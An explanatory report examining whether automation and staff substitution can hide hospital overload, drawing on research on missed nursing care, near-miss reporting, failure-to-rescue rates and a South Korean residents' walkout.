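# Can automation hide the warning signals institutions rely on to detect overload?

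## How an institution finds out that it is overloaded

Hospitals, airlines, call centres and companies that run AI systems all depend on people who check work and fix mistakes. A group's oversight capacity is the amount of work it can check in a given time well enough to catch and correct errors. Overload occurs when the work that needs checking exceeds that capacity. Institutions seldom measure either quantity directly. Their managers infer overload from side effects such as skipped tasks, lengthening queues, incident reports and complaints. A warning signal is anything observable that tends to change when overload sets in.

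Many understaffed institutions now use software to do some of the work that the missing staff would have done. This is a form of substitution, which means giving work that scarce staff did, or should have done, to software or other workers. Substitution may end the overload, or it may leave the overload in place and remove the side effects that would have alerted managers to it. Hospital nursing is a good first example because nurses both catch errors and raise the alarm. *Nursing and Patient Safety* (Phillips, Malliaris and Bakerjian, 2021) points out that a doctor may spend only 30 to 45 minutes a day with even a critically ill patient, leaving nurses to watch for deterioration and detect errors.

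### From strain to decision

For example, a nurse may be working at night on a general ward with more patients than one person can get round. One patient has a National Early Warning Score of 2. The score adds up how far vital signs such as pulse, breathing and blood pressure depart from normal, and at this level the hospital's protocol requires a new set of observations within six hours. The nurse is busy with a sicker patient and does not take them. The nurse might write this in the notes, file an incident report, tell the nurse in charge, or do none of these things. Some weeks later, a manager looks at a percentage for that ward in a table covering all the wards.

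Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) studied this protocol in use in *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs*, using three years of electronic timestamps from 32 wards of one hospital in the south of England. They counted an observation as missed once it was overdue by more than 67% of the set interval, or about ten hours after the previous observation for a patient on a six-hour schedule. On that measure, nurses missed 17.1% of all observations and 44% of those for the patients in most danger, whose last score was above 5.

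There are five steps between the nurse's bad night and any remedy. Staff come under strain, the strain affects the work, someone records the problem or speaks up about it, these reports are combined into a figure, and someone makes a decision. The process can fail at any step.

Strain may not affect the work at all, because staff can absorb it. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, spent 239 hours observing 26 nurses in nine American hospitals. Nine out of ten of the nurses they followed for an entire shift stayed late to finish their patients' care, for 45 minutes on average. The extra time was unpaid, so it would not appear in overtime costs. When nurses cannot finish everything, they choose what to leave out. *Missed Nursing Care* (2019), a primer from PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website, describes a model in which this choice depends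 on the nurse's judgement of what matters most, personal values, habit, and what colleagues seem to regard as normal. Under repeated pressure, leaving out care can become routine, and once it is routine, staff do not usually report it.

Tucker and Edmondson found that the heaviest loss of warning signals came between a problem's effect and any record of it. They observed 166 problems, such as missing medication, broken equipment or two demands at the same moment. In 93% of cases the nurse did what it took to continue caring for the patient and told nobody. Most of the nurses they interviewed believed that their manager expected this of them. One said, "My manager is not interested in hearing about things if they are small." The sample was small, and the study covered disruptions of every sort, not overload specifically. But the researchers had chosen nearly all the hospitals for their reputation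 for excellent nursing, so there is little reason to think that ordinary hospitals did better.

Hospitals often fail to record even clear harm to patients. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) asked hospitals whether their systems had recorded injuries that its reviewers had already identified. Of 266 harm events, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems, and the inspectors could not tell whether another 16% were recorded, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The most common reason an event was missing, in 46% of cases, was that staff did not regard it as harm.

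Accurate records can mislead when they are aggregated. Redfern and colleagues looked separately at registered nurses and at nursing assistants, who have no formal training requirement and take over some of the nurses' tasks. Each extra hour of assistant time per patient per day was associated with a missed-observation rate about 4.6% lower across all patients, but there was no such association among the sickest. Because the sickest patients accounted for only 6% of observations, a manager who read the ward total would see an improvement that had not reached the patients most likely to die within a day. These are modest associations from a single hospital, but they are an example of substitution, by people rather than machines, in which the overall figure improves while the most important part of it does not.

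The last step is a decision, but a figure can reach the people responsible without leading to one. The American hospitals had captured 94 of the harm events. Of the 48 that the inspectors had enough information to follow up, the hospitals investigated 17 and made changes after 11. In a companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the inspectors judged that federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events to outside authorities. The hospitals had reported five. Infrequent reviews can also delay a decision. In England, the guidance body NICE asks hospital boards to review each ward's nursing numbers at least twice a year, drawing on the "red flag" events that staff have reported. A ward that became overloaded the week after one review could wait almost six months for the next.

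### Four kinds of warning signal

Warning signals differ in who has to act before they exist and in how soon after overload begins a manager could see them.

| Kind of signal | Examples on a ward | Who must act for it to exist | How late it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | Overdue observations, queues, paid overtime | Nobody has to choose to report; a system must log the work | Hours, if anyone looks |
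| Voluntary reports | Incident and near-miss reports, staff surveys of missed care | A member of staff must notice, judge the event worth reporting, and find the time | Days to months |
| Complaints | Staff objections to an assignment; letters from patients and families | Someone must object and accept the trouble that may follow | The same shift, for a spoken protest; weeks or more, for a letter |
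| Outcomes | Falls, infections, deaths | Nobody has to choose, but someone must classify and count | After the harm, sometimes by years |

The same lapse can belong to more than one row. Missed care is necessary care that staff delay, leave incomplete or do not give. In the hospital with electronic charts, it left a trace. Nearly everywhere else, according to PSNet, figures on missed care come from asking nurses or patients. These are voluntary reports, so they depend on memory and candour. Across the 42 studies in one review, between 55% and 98% of nurses said they had missed at least one item of required care in the period they were asked about, often their last shift. An electronic trace does not show why care was missed. The patient may have been having an X-ray, or asleep, when the observation was due.

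A near miss is an error or hazard that could have caused harm but did not. Unlike a late observation, it becomes a signal only if someone spots it, and overloaded people are worse at spotting errors. Few near-miss reports may therefore mean that a ward is safe, or that its staff have not had time to look for errors.

A workload complaint is a statement by staff, formal or informal, that an assignment is too heavy to do safely. American nurses have a set procedure for making one. To use the *Assignment Despite Objection* form from the union National Nurses United, a nurse must first object aloud to the supervisor, usually at the start of the shift. If that fails, the nurse writes down the reason, the likely effect on patients, the supervisor's name, the time and the supervisor's reply, and ticks boxes for missed breaks and unplanned overtime. The union's instructions, *A Nurses' Guide to Filling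 Out an Assignment Despite Objection (ADO) Form*, send one copy each to the supervisor, a practice committee and the union's representative, and the nurse keeps the fourth. Because other people hold copies, a manager cannot get rid of the record. Of the four kinds of signal, only a complaint can arrive before any care has suffered. However, it requires a named person to challenge a superior at the busiest moment of the day.

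Patients and families also complain, usually without knowing how many nurses were on duty. *The impact of heavy nurse workload and patient/family complaints on workplace violence* links their hostile reactions to nurses' inability to give effective care under heavy workloads, and therefore recommends that managers take such complaints seriously.

Outcomes are the hardest signals to ignore but the slowest to appear. One is failure to rescue, when a patient dies after a complication. Nursing researchers use this measure because it depends on someone noticing the complication in time. The American inspectors examined harm to patients who left hospital in October 2018, and the hospitals answered questions about it in 2023.

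### Relief and masking

A warning signal can fall because overload has fallen (relief), or it can fall even though the overload it used to indicate persists (masking).

A hypothetical ward shows how alike the two can look. On each shift, 28 patients need a nurse to check their vital signs and act on anything abnormal, but the nurses on duty can do this properly for only 20. They take the readings by hand, run out of time, and leave eight patients' observations overdue, which the electronic chart logs. The hospital then fits sensors that take every reading on schedule, and the number of overdue observations drops to zero.

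Taking readings may have taken up so much of the shift that the nurses, once freed from it, can attend properly to all 28 patients. Oversight capacity then matches the work, and the zero on the manager's chart correctly indicates that there is no overload. Alternatively, the hospital may use the saved time to run the ward with one nurse fewer. Capacity then stays at 20, and eight patients have punctual, complete readings that nobody looks at, but the chart still shows zero. In a middle case, which is probably common, capacity rises to 24. Overload halves but the signal disappears entirely, so the chart exaggerates a real improvement.

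The manager can't tell from the line alone which version is true. That takes a second measurement that tracks the catching of errors more directly, such as how long a nurse takes to reach the bedside after an abnormal reading.

Warning signals can also mislead an institution without any automation. Between 2005 and 2009 the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital at Stafford in England, gave care so poor that it led to a public inquiry. RSSB's *Mid-Staffordshire NHS*, an account of the case for the British rail industry, quotes the finding that the board made savings by cutting staffing levels "which were already insufficient", while it went on ignoring the concerns of staff. Yet the number of serious incidents in which the trust's records listed nurse staffing as a factor fell from 381 in 2005 to 336, then 332, then 272 in 2008. A board member who saw only those figures could have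 taken them for good news. In 2009, the year in which the chief executive and the chair left, the count jumped to 435. The counts alone don't establish whether staffing had got worse by then or staff had become readier to report it. But it is hard to attribute the earlier fall, of more than a quarter, to an easing of the shortage, because it happened during a period of cuts.

### What has to be true for automation to mask overload

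The claim that AI can hide overload in this way depends on four premises, which must all be true of the same signal in the same place. Evidence could show any of them to be false.

1. The signal depends on human strain or on human recording. Skipped rounds and workload complaints plainly do, and deaths much less so. The dependence can also be weaker than it looks. Redfern and colleagues calculated that a whole extra hour of registered-nurse time per patient per day would cut missed observations among the sickest by less than one percentage point, and concluded that most departures from the protocol had other causes, clinical judgement among them. If a signal hardly follows overload in the first place, automation has little to mask.

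2. Substitution removes that strain or that recording. This turns on which task the software takes over. Sensors that take readings abolish the skipped round. A system that produces alarms for nurses to answer could add to the strain, and complaints might then go up. The National Nurses United form already has a box for technology that interferes with a nurse's judgement or does not work as intended.

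3. The ability to catch and correct errors stays low, or falls. Here lies the whole difference between masking and relief, and it is the hardest of the four to observe, because the usual evidence of low capacity is the very signal that has just gone quiet. Any test needs a measure of error-catching that does not pass through the automated task.

4. No other signal takes over. Software leaves traces of its own, such as a queue of unanswered alerts, and these may be better than what they replace. According to Fierce Healthcare, the harm events that American hospitals did capture came to light most often through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time patient monitoring (40%), neither of which has to wait for a nurse to file a report. Regulators can also count staff directly. Since July 2025 hospitals in Washington State have had to notify the state when they fill less than 80% of the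 nurse staffing assignments in their own plans in a month, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries. That count does not depend on anyone's feeling tired or speaking up. It does depend on the plan, though, and a hospital that writes a thinner plan because software has taken over the observations could meet the threshold with fewer nurses than before.

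## Failure to rescue: what thin staffing does to patients

Failure to rescue means death after a complication. Pneumonia, bleeding and blood clots follow some operations even in excellent hospitals, and most patients survive them, but a slow response can be fatal. Of the widely used measures that don't rely on overloaded staff to report their own difficulties, failure to rescue comes closest to measuring how well a hospital catches errors.

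### Dividing deaths by complications

Jeffrey Silber and colleagues introduced the measure in 1992. They had reviewed roughly 6,000 gallbladder and prostate operations, as *Post-Operative Care of the Cancer Patient* recounts, to find out why death rates varied between American hospitals. They worked with three rates. The complication rate is the share of all patients who develop a complication, and the death rate is the share of all patients who die. The new rate was:

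failure-to-rescue rate = deaths among patients with complications ÷ all patients with complications

Silber's original definition treats everyone who dies as having had a complication, even if the records mention none. The three rates then fit together exactly:

death rate = complication rate × failure-to-rescue rate

Aiken, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction*, counted deaths in this way for 232,342 surgical patients in Pennsylvania. Of these patients, 23.2% had a major complication, and 8.4% of those died. Multiplying the two percentages gives the overall death rate, 2.0%.

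The split is useful because complications and deaths after complications have different causes. Silber's team found that complications depended mostly on the patients, while death after a complication depended more on the hospital and less on how ill the patient had been on admission. The measure's sponsors later explained the reasoning in *Failure to Rescue 30-Day Mortality (risk adjusted)*, their application for endorsement by the National Quality Forum, an American standards body. Suppose two hospitals have the same death rate, but one has more complications. If complications come mainly from how sick the patients are, a patient should prefer the hospital with more of them, because it has kept deaths equally low among sicker people. The denominator also includes only patients who are already seriously ill, so errors in adjusting for illness matter less.

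*The Perioperative Surgical Home* reports that in the United States from 2005 to 2007, death rates after surgery ranged from 3.5% in the hospitals with the lowest mortality to 6.9% in those with the highest. Both groups had similar rates of complications, but among patients with major complications, 12.5% died in the low-mortality hospitals and 21.4% in the high-mortality ones.

The sponsors also argue that the measure makes differences easier to detect. When two hospitals have equal complication rates, comparing their failure-to-rescue rates gives at least as much statistical power as comparing their death rates. The gain is usually small, however, because both comparisons rest on the same deaths, and a hospital has few of them.

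### Recognise, relay, react

*Post-Operative Care of the Cancer Patient* cites Burke and colleagues, who divide a rescue into three stages: recognise, relay and react. If a patient starts to bleed internally two days after an operation, a nurse has to measure the rising pulse and falling blood pressure and recognise the danger. The nurse then has to reach a doctor and explain that the case is urgent. The doctor has to come, work out the cause and treat it, perhaps by operating again. *Human factors in escalating acute ward care* notes that patients who die after a cardiac arrest have often shown warning signs that staff did not manage adequately.

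Every stage takes time from somebody who has other patients, and a rescue fails if any stage fails. The weakest stage therefore limits a ward's oversight capacity. Punctual readings do little for the bleeding patient if the only doctor on duty is busy elsewhere. The failure-to-rescue rate covers all three stages together, so it is a fair test of the whole process, but a hospital with a bad rate still has to find out which stage failed.

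### Where the measure goes wrong

Researchers mostly identify complications from hospital discharge codes, but they do not agree on which codes to use. *Failure-to-rescue in surgical practice* (Varrella, Benzoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 131 different complications in use across 295 studies. A long list lowers the failure-to-rescue rate by including milder cases. Counting only deaths in hospital also lowers the rate, because it misses patients who die after going home.

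The codes themselves can be wrong. *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery* (Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek, 2026) applied a standard American definition to Swiss hospital records. When reviewers had earlier checked that definition against patients' notes, they confirmed 82 of 100 flagged cases. In two-thirds of the false alarms, the patient already had the problem on arrival at the hospital.

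Better detection can also lower the failure-to-rescue rate without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital records complications in 100 patients, and ten of them die. It then installs monitors that detect mild complications in another 25 patients, all of whom would have survived even if staff had overlooked the complications, as they would have without the monitors. The rate falls from 10% to 8%, but the same ten patients die. Silber's rule of counting every death does not correct for this, because the added patients all survive. This is a serious problem for using failure to rescue as an independent check on automated monitoring. The remedy is to set the list of complications in advance and limit it to conditions too severe to overlook.

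The measure's other major weakness is that it relies on small numbers of cases and deaths. Of the 143 Swiss hospitals that treated patients with the listed complications, only 61 had at least 100 cases in five years. The median hospital among those 61 had 48 deaths in that time, or about ten a year. A single ward has far fewer, so a hospital cannot use the ward's rate to detect overload within a few months.

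In national data, Schwappach and colleagues found that the odds of death after a complication were 3.1 times as high in the worst hospital as in the best, after adjusting for patients' characteristics. They estimated that 1,045 of 7,114 deaths might be due to below-average hospital performance. But they could not reliably separate performance from coding habits and unmeasured illness, and for 29 of the 61 hospitals the rating of better, worse or as expected depended on the statistical model.

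### More patients per nurse

Aiken and colleagues examined whether staffing accounts for some of these differences. They surveyed 10,184 nurses in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals, worked out the average number of patients per nurse in each hospital, and compared it with deaths within 30 days of admission. They adjusted for the patients' age, illnesses and type of surgery, and for the hospital's size, teaching status and technology. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death. They calculated that the odds would be 31% higher with eight patients per nurse than with four.

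The odds of failure to rescue also rose by 7% per additional patient, so in this very large sample the specialised measure was no more sensitive to staffing than the plain death rate. The nurses' own condition changed much more, with each additional patient associated with 23% higher odds of burnout and 15% higher odds of job dissatisfaction. Burnout was also common, affecting 43% of the nurses, while only 2% of the patients died. A hospital could therefore detect a rise in burnout long before it had enough deaths to detect a rise in mortality. Because exhaustion depends on human strain, software that lightened the work would probably affect this signal first.

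A comparison between hospitals at one moment cannot show that workload caused the deaths, because a hospital that is short of nurses may be short of much else. Identifying the steps between workload and death can strengthen the case. Ball, Bruyneel and colleagues (2018), in *Post-operative mortality, missed care and nurse staffing in nine countries*, tested whether missed care is one of those steps. They combined records of 422,730 surgical patients in 300 European hospitals with a survey of 26,516 nurses, who marked which of 13 necessary activities they had left undone on their last shift for lack of time. Each additional patient per nurse was again associated with 7% higher odds of death, and each 10% increase in missed care with 16% higher odds.

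They then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable accounts for the link between two others. If patients die because overstretched nurses leave care undone, the link between staffing and death should weaken once the statistical model includes missed care. It weakened modestly, with the extra odds of death per additional patient falling from 6.8% to 5.6%. In a fuller model that estimated all the paths at once, the path through missed care was just distinguishable from zero and the direct path from staffing to death was not, although the best estimate for the direct path was more than twice that for the path through missed care. Much of the association may run through something other than the omissions that nurses reported.

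The analysis also depends on each hospital's habits having stayed much the same, because the patients left hospital between 2007 and 2009 and the nurses answered the survey in 2009 and 2010. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot prove causation, but argue that finding the predicted pathway makes a causal link more credible.

The correlations that Ball and colleagues found can't settle what automation would do, because we would expect them whether undone tasks themselves kill patients or are mostly a sign that nurses have no time to think about their patients. If the undone tasks are what kill patients, software that does them will bring relief. If the main problem is nurses' lack of time to think, the software will mask it. Ball and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor missed care to detect problems before patients die. This is sensible either way, as long as the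 overloaded nurses are still the people who do the tasks.

### The same ward on a bad day

Comparing a ward with itself also strengthens the case. Griffiths, Ball, Bloor and colleagues (2018), in *Nurse staffing levels, missed vital signs and mortality in hospitals*, did this in the English hospital where Redfern and colleagues counted late observations. They followed patients through their first five days in hospital. For each day a ward had fewer registered-nurse hours per patient than its own average, the patient's hazard of death, meaning the rate at which patients die at any given point in their stay, was 3% higher. When they compared staffing with the planned level instead, the figure was 9%. Because the study covered only one hospital, differences in wealth or management between hospitals cannot explain these results.

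When registered-nurse staffing fell below 80% of the ward's average, the extra risk unexpectedly disappeared from the data. The researchers doubt the staffing records for those days because managers probably sent nurses from other wards to fill the biggest gaps, and the hospital's data did not capture the moves. If so, the records were least reliable on the days when managers would most have needed them.

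The project also examined whether missed vital signs observations explain the link between staffing and death, with mixed results. PSNet's summary reports that low staffing, missed observations, longer stays and deaths were all correlated, but a review of patient records found no direct relationship between staffing and safety. *Having more registered nurses on general wards is linked to lower mortality*, published on NIHR Evidence by the project's public funder, describes missed observations as one possible factor in a complex relationship.

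A ward's own average staffing is a poor baseline when the ward is always short of nurses. In *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, Juvé-Udina, Adamuz and colleagues (2025) instead compared the nursing hours patients required with the hours available, which comes close to measuring overload directly. Their data covered 183,085 patients in eight public hospitals in Catalonia. On average, patients needed 4.5 hours of registered nursing a day, but the wards had enough nurses to provide only 2.6. Patients on wards that could supply more than 90% of the required hours had a risk of dying in hospital 0.41 times that of other patients.

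This effect is large enough, compared with the few per cent per patient or per day in other studies, to warrant some suspicion. Sicker patients require more hours, so sickness by itself pushes a patient below the 90% threshold. The study adjusted for age, sex, type of admission, reason for admission, and the kind of ward and hospital, but not for severity of illness. It also set the threshold where outcomes were best in the same data. The direction of the result agrees with earlier work, but these choices probably explain some of its size.

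Experiments in this field are rare, and all 38 studies in the review by Varrella and colleagues were retrospective. One exception, a large randomised trial by Douglas and colleagues, concerns the recognise stage. *The Role of Surveillance in the Association Between the Nurse Work Environment* (Connell, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that closer physical assessment by ward nurses can prevent deaths.

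### Assistants in place of nurses

Hospitals that can't recruit registered nurses often hire more nursing assistants instead, so this is the best-studied form of substitution on a ward. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* (Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues, 2018) examined how well it works, using records of 138,133 patients from the same English hospital.

Each additional hour of registered-nurse time per patient over the first five days was associated with a 3% lower hazard of death, while additional assistant hours made no detectable difference. Yet a day with fewer assistants than usual was associated with a 4% higher hazard. Both findings can hold if wards have an optimal number of assistants, with patients doing worse when there are more or fewer. In a curved model, patients did seem to do worse when assistant hours were further above or below average, but the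 model fitted the data no better than a straight line. A ward needs its usual number of assistants, but extra assistants are at best a partial substitute for missing registered nurses.

The researchers suggest that extra assistants might do harm because they take over more of the direct care, so registered nurses spend less time with patients and have fewer chances to assess them outside scheduled observations. A nurse who helps a patient wash may notice that he has become confused since the morning, even though no task list would include checking for this. If this explanation is right, it would apply to any substitute that takes over routine contact with patients, whether a person or a machine.

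In this hospital, more assistant time was associated with fewer late observations, as Redfern and colleagues found, but not with fewer deaths. The warning signal and the outcome behind it therefore responded differently to the same substitution of assistants for nurses. A manager could not have seen this difference in the NHS's standard staffing figure, care hours per patient day, because it adds the hours of nurses and assistants together.

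### A hospital that lost its residents

In February 2024 the South Korean government announced a 65% increase in medical-school places. On 20 February more than 95% of the country's residents, who are doctors in specialist training, resigned in protest, and the walkout lasted until August 2025. Because the residents left suddenly and for reasons unrelated to how ill patients were, the walkout provides better evidence about cause than a comparison between well-staffed and badly staffed hospitals. Some earlier evidence suggested that residents matter to rescue. The National Quality Forum form cites American data in which hospitals with many residents per bed had 14% lower odds of failure to rescue than hospitals with none, though teaching hospitals differ in other ways.

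Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Residents' Mass Resignation in Cardiovascular Surgery*, compared open-heart and major aortic operations at one teaching hospital between 20 February and 30 November 2023 with those on the same dates in 2024. Senior surgeons led every operation in both years, but care around the operation changed much more. Before the walkout, one resident on call covered the ward and another covered intensive care, with a more senior doctor on call at home. Afterwards, one consultant covered both. The hospital made up for the missing residents without using AI. Physician assistants took the first calls, nurses received written protocols for non-urgent problems, and the hospital added six physician and surgical assistants between August and October.

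| Indicator | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 422 | 259 |
| Median wait for surgery | 17 days | 36 days |
| Consultants' median working week | 60 hours | 80 hours |
| Median stay in intensive care, September to November | 67 hours | 27 hours |
| Deaths within 30 days | 13 of 422 (3.1%) | 11 of 259 (4.2%) |
| Patients with a listed complication | 137 of 422 (32.5%) | 93 of 259 (35.9%) |
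| Deaths in hospital after a complication | 14 of 137 (10.2%) | 18 of 93 (19.4%) |

After adjustment for other risks, the odds of failure to rescue were 3.64 times as high without the residents. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 1.33 to 9.98. The odds of death within 30 days were 1.62 times as high, with an interval from 0.56 to 4.69. That interval includes both a fall of almost half and a more than fourfold rise, so the data are too imprecise to support Lee and colleagues' statement that 30-day mortality did not change. The intervals for the two measures overlap widely, so the study cannot establish that the residents' absence affected one more than the other.

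In the raw figures, the odds of death after a complication roughly doubled. Adjusting for factors such as kidney disease, heart function and blood transfusion raised the odds ratio to 3.64. With only 32 deaths in all, a handful of different outcomes would have changed that estimate a lot. None of the comparisons between matching parts of the two years reached statistical significance without adjustment.

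The unit also lost its clinical fellows in March 2024, when their contracts ended, and its valve specialist, who resigned in August. In the first months after the walkout, the hospital postponed planned surgery and operated on sicker patients, whose median predicted risk of death was 4.0%, compared with 1.9% a year earlier. By the autumn, predicted risk was back to about its 2023 level, but six of 32 patients with complications died that autumn, compared with four of 46 the year before. Sicker patients are therefore less likely to explain the whole rise, though a difference of two deaths is weak evidence.

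The two death figures in the table differ in time limit as well as denominator. The failure-to-rescue figure includes deaths in hospital after 30 days, and the 30-day figure does not. In 2024, 18 patients died in hospital after a complication, but only 11 patients died of any cause within 30 days, so at least seven of the 18 died later. In 2023, at least one did. Dividing the deaths in hospital after a complication (14 in 2023 and 18 in 2024) by all the patients who had surgery gives a rate that rises from 3.3% to 6.9%. The headline 30-day figure therefore missed much of the deterioration because of its time limit, and a plain count of deaths in hospital would have shown a good part of it.

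By the autumn, the unit looked more efficient on some measures than it had before the residents left. Operations were shorter, patients came off ventilators sooner, and the median stay in intensive care had fallen by more than half. Lee and colleagues suggest that this was because surgeons no longer had to teach while they operated, consultants made decisions faster, and ward beds were easier to find with fewer patients.

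The shortage was obvious to everyone at the hospital, though. Operations fell by 58% in the first months, waiting times more than doubled over the full year, and consultants were working 80-hour weeks. The case supports the limited claim that indicators differ in sensitivity, and that a unit's ability to rescue patients can decline while its headline death rate shows no clear change. It is not an example of masking, because the queue and the long hours made the shortage visible. But both signals depended on the scarce staff, and the queue was already easing by the autumn, when the median wait was 29 days, compared with 27 a year earlier. If some substitute had restored the number of operations and shortened the consultants' week without restoring overnight monitoring of patients, the hospital would have had little evidence of a problem except a 30-day death rate that had barely moved and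 a failure-to-rescue rate based on 18 deaths.

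## How well missed care, near-miss reports and complaints reveal overload

Most staff shortages are harder to see than a mass resignation. When a ward is a nurse or two short, waiting times may hardly change, and managers learn of it mainly through missed care, incident reports and complaints. All of these signals were unreliable long before hospitals used AI. Reported missed care follows staffing fairly well, but near-miss reports can become less frequent as the workload grows, and complaints depend on whether staff believe anyone will act on them.

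### Missed care

The results of a missed-care survey depend on its wording. The American nursing researcher Beatrice Kalisch created the best-known questionnaire, MISSCARE, in which staff estimate how often their unit misses various kinds of care and give the reasons. The European survey that Ball and colleagues used covered only tasks that nurses themselves had left undone for lack of time. This wording measures overload more directly because it leaves out care missed for other reasons, such as a drug that never arrived, but it relies on each nurse to judge the cause correctly.

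Missed care can be treated as a sign of overload mainly because it varies with staffing. *Understaffing linked to omissions in care*, a summary of research from Europe, Asia and the United States in the Australian union magazine The Lamp, describes overwhelming evidence that nurses report more missed care where staffing is lower. PSNet lists staffing, the work environment and teamwork as the most consistent predictors, while individual nurses' characteristics hardly matter. A high figure for missed care therefore probably reflects conditions on the ward more than the temperament of the nurses who reported it.

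Registered nurses report more missed care than nursing assistants do, perhaps because they know of more care that a patient should have had. If a ward replaces some of its nurses with assistants, reported missed care could fall only because different people are answering the questionnaire.

Missed care might also give early warning, because nurses do not drop tasks at random. In the research that PSNet summarises, they most often missed care for emotional and psychological needs, and less often care for physical ones. Nurses under growing strain might stop comforting anxious patients before they start to overlook infections, and a manager who noticed the first change could prevent the second. But the order varies with the method of measurement. In some studies nurses most often missed helping patients to walk, turning them in bed and cleaning their mouths, while in others they most often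 missed surveillance, the repeated checks that detect deterioration. If surveillance is among the first tasks nurses drop, oversight capacity has already run out by the time missed care rises. A comparison between hospitals, like the one by Ball and colleagues, can't settle this because it doesn't show whether missed care rises before deaths do.

The simplest measure, the share of nurses who missed any care, has little room to rise. It was 75% in eight of the European studies The Lamp describes. On a ward where nine in ten nurses already miss something, care can get much worse while the share rises by only a few points. The number of tasks each nurse missed is a more sensitive measure.

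A questionnaire given to nurses cannot pick up omissions they are unaware of. Tucker and Edmondson describe a nurse who forgot to give a patient his medicines for an entire shift. That nurse would not have reported the omission if asked on the way home. Some researchers also survey patients. Patients know whether anyone helped them wash, but few could say whether anyone had looked at their blood results.

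### Near-miss reports

A near miss enters the manager's count only if someone notices it and then reports it:

reports = near misses × share that staff notice × share of those that staff report

Suppose a ward has 100 near misses in an ordinary month. Staff notice half of them and report a fifth of those, so the manager receives ten reports. In a month of overload the ward has 150 near misses, but the hurried staff notice only 40% of them and report only a tenth of those. The manager receives six reports, 40% fewer than in the ordinary month, even though near misses have risen by half.

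The numbers are invented, but wards do seem to differ enough in their willingness to report that a count can mean the opposite of what it appears to mean. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied eight units in two urban teaching hospitals, expecting to find fewer drug errors where the leadership was better. For six months, investigators looked for errors by reading charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. They tended to find more errors in units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly, with a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

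Edmondson's explanation is that staff in these units were more willing to report their errors. She divided the errors by how investigators had learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with the manager's coaching at 0.79. For errors that investigators also found in charts, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if managers influence reporting more than they influence errors, but with only eight units, chance could easily explain the gap between the two correlations. Better support came from a second researcher, who observed each unit, interviewed its staff and ranked the units by openness about mistakes without knowing the error counts. That ranking matched the error counts closely, with one unit out of place. Edmondson acknowledges that her data cannot separate the errors staff made from the errors someone detected.

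A nurse in one of the more punitive units recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001). Wards in the same hospital differed in this way, so a hospital's total can include low counts from both safe wards and wards where staff are afraid to report.

Lack of time, like fear, can keep staff from reporting problems. Tucker found that a nurse's average task took two minutes, while documenting a problem could take seven, according to Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem*. In a survey described in *Patient Safety Culture*, 82% of nurses had reported no incident in the past year, and nurses complained that the form was complicated and they had no time to complete it. Many also see little point in reporting something that did no harm. Of 1,105 nurses in the survey behind *Patient and Staff Safety*, more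 than 80% thought staff should report every medication error, but only 36% thought they should report near misses.

### Do reports fall when the work gets heavier?

Studies have found conflicting evidence of a link between workload and reporting. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, surveyed 2,200 operating-theatre nurses at one Chinese hospital. Of the 1,551 who had seen a near miss in the past year, 30.8% had formally reported at least one. Fear of blame deterred 63% of all the nurses surveyed, and lack of time deterred 57%.

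In a study by Li and colleagues, nurses who had reported a near miss felt under less time pressure than those who had seen one and not reported it. After adjustment for other factors, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. But one of those factors was a score for barriers to reporting, which included lack of time, so the adjustment may have removed some of the effect of time pressure on reporting.

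The same survey also bears on whether busy nurses notice near misses. Nurses who worked on five or more operations a day were less likely to recall seeing a near miss than those who worked on one or two, but nurses who felt more time pressure were slightly more likely to recall one. The statistical model explained little of the variation between nurses, so neither result is strong evidence.

The Covid-19 pandemic increased the strain on many hospitals within weeks. In *What Has Been the Impact of Covid-19 on Safety Culture?*, Denning, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined weekly incident reports at a group of five London hospitals. In six of the eight weeks after the first Covid patient arrived, the number of reports was more than three standard deviations below average, far outside ordinary variation. Reports of near misses and harmless incidents fell, while reports of harm did not change significantly.

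Denning and colleagues suggest that staff may have had less time to report or thought it less important, or that fewer incidents occurred because the hospitals had stopped routine work. A drop in routine work should also have reduced reports of harm, unless the remaining patients were in more danger, which they may well have been. Reports also fell at another British teaching hospital, but *Impact of New Clinical Policies during the COVID-19 Pandemic on Clinical Incidents* found that the change was not statistically significant after correction for the amount of patient care. At a Dutch organisation that supports people with intellectual disabilities, reports of medication errors dropped when the restrictions began. A fall in activity may be a less likely explanation there, since clients presumably went on taking their medicines, and *Impact of the initial response to COVID‐19 on long‐term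 care* gives workload as a possible reason.

In *An observational study on the rate of reporting of adverse event*, Cook, Jones and colleagues matched daily incident reports with nurse staffing on 51 wards of an English mental health trust, covering 40,123 ward-days. They looked at incidents in which staff were the victims, mostly of aggression by patients. The data fitted two patterns, one with a moderate rate of reports and one with almost none. The more registered nurses a ward needed, in the judgement of its own staff, the more likely it was to follow the low-reporting pattern. When a late or night shift had more registered nurses than it needed, the ward was more likely to follow the moderate-reporting pattern. Cook and colleagues think busy staff put care ahead of reporting.

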